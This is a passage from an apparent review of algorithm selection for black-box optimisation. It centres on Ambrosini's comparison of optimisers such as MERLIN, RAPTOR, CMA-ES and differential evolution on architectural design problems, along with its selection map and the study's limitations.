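The second step addresses a weakness of these systems. At present they rarely show why a program works, so users have little basis for judging whether it suits a new problem. Ambrosini showed that this kind of analysis is possible by removing components one at a time from two hand-designed algorithms. The third and fourth steps look harder because they depend on features that identify the right class for a new problem. Tanaka and colleagues' predictors, which used the standard features, failed on functions they had not been trained on.

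The paper proposes class-specific design but contains no experiments, so the case for it rests on argument. Testing it would require setting aside some problems from the class before the language model writes anything, then comparing the finished algorithm with well-tuned standard methods on those problems, using the same budget. Public benchmark suites are poorly suited to this test because the model's training data may include both their formulas and algorithms that do well on them.

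### Optimisers for architects

Ambrosini's study is a practical example of choosing an algorithm for a class of problems. It compares eleven optimisers in SilverHawk, a plug-in for the architectural design software Grasshopper, with those in four existing tools. Two of the eleven are new. MERLIN is CMA-ES, except that differential evolution produces a fifth of each generation's points. RAPTOR is based on particle swarm optimisation, in which points move towards the best positions found so far.

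The table shows which optimisers led on each kind of problem after a quarter of the budget and at the end of the run.

| Problems | Variables | Budget | Best after a quarter | Best at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven shifted and rotated test functions | 30 | 1,200 evaluations | MERLIN | MERLIN |
| Round trips through 15 and 20 cities | 15 and 20 | 1,200 evaluations | not recorded | CMA-ES, MERLIN |
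| Office building (energy, overheating, daylight) | 22, four of them yes-or-no | 1,200 evaluations | RAPTOR | Differential evolution |
| Concrete roof | 85 | 15 minutes | RAPTOR | MERLIN, CMA-ES |

Ambrosini turns these results into a selection map, which recommends an optimiser based on the type and number of variables and when the run will stop. The map applies Rice's scheme to features the architect knows before the first evaluation. Knowing them in advance matters because, at Tanaka and colleagues' rate of 50 evaluations per variable, measuring the features of a 30-variable problem would take 1,500 evaluations, more than the whole budget.

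Choosing the wrong algorithm matters much more on the roof than on the office building. On the office building, the best version of differential evolution reached a median energy demand of 12.03 kWh per square metre a year, and CMA-ES 12.11, less than 1% more. CMA-ES was also about 3% worse on daylight and 9% worse on overheating, though the overheating difference could be due to chance. On the roof, the same version of differential evolution ended with 1.50 cm of sag, more than twice the 0.70 cm for CMA-ES. An architect who is unsure which kind of problem they have would therefore risk less by choosing CMA-ES, which Ambrosini calls the safest single choice.

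SilverHawk also has an automatic selector, which switches between several of the optimisers during a run. It came second on the test functions with ten variables and fourth on the roof, but was near the bottom on the test functions with 30 variables. Harris hawks optimisation, one of the optimisers it switches between, had the best average rank on the 30-variable functions when their best points were mostly at the centre of the search space, so an architect who relied on those results would have picked it. It had the worst average rank after Ambrosini shifted and rotated the functions.

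The best choice also depends on how long each evaluation takes. RBFOpt, an optimiser in one of the existing tools, fits a mathematical model to the values so far and uses it to choose the next point. This takes about 1.75 seconds per evaluation, so it managed only 418 analyses of the roof in 15 minutes and ended at 1.90 cm. After the same number of analyses, CMA-ES was at 2.47 cm. If a model-based method needs v times fewer evaluations than a rival with negligible computing time of its own, the two take equally long when one evaluation lasts

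1.75 / (v − 1) seconds.

For v = 2, this is 1.75 seconds. On the roof, where an analysis takes 0.4 seconds, RBFOpt would finish sooner only if it needed less than a fifth as many evaluations. For a simulation that takes several minutes, its computing time would hardly matter.

The map has not been tested on new problems, and some of its rows are based on little evidence. The tests included only one building, approximated by a statistical model, and only one roof, with five runs per optimiser. Ambrosini suggests that differential evolution did well on the building because the problem had yes-or-no variables and a few variables had most of the influence, but did not vary either property to check. The existing tools ran with their default settings. Ambrosini develops SilverHawk, which will be free of charge, and chose the main statistical comparisons for the roof after seeing some of the results.

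The large differences on the roof are still good evidence for an architect designing a similar one, since every run of MERLIN and CMA-ES beat every run of the existing tools. If the building model instead has twenty yes-or-no choices, the map offers only one loosely similar example, and a few short trial runs of both CMA-ES and differential evolution on that model would probably be more informative.
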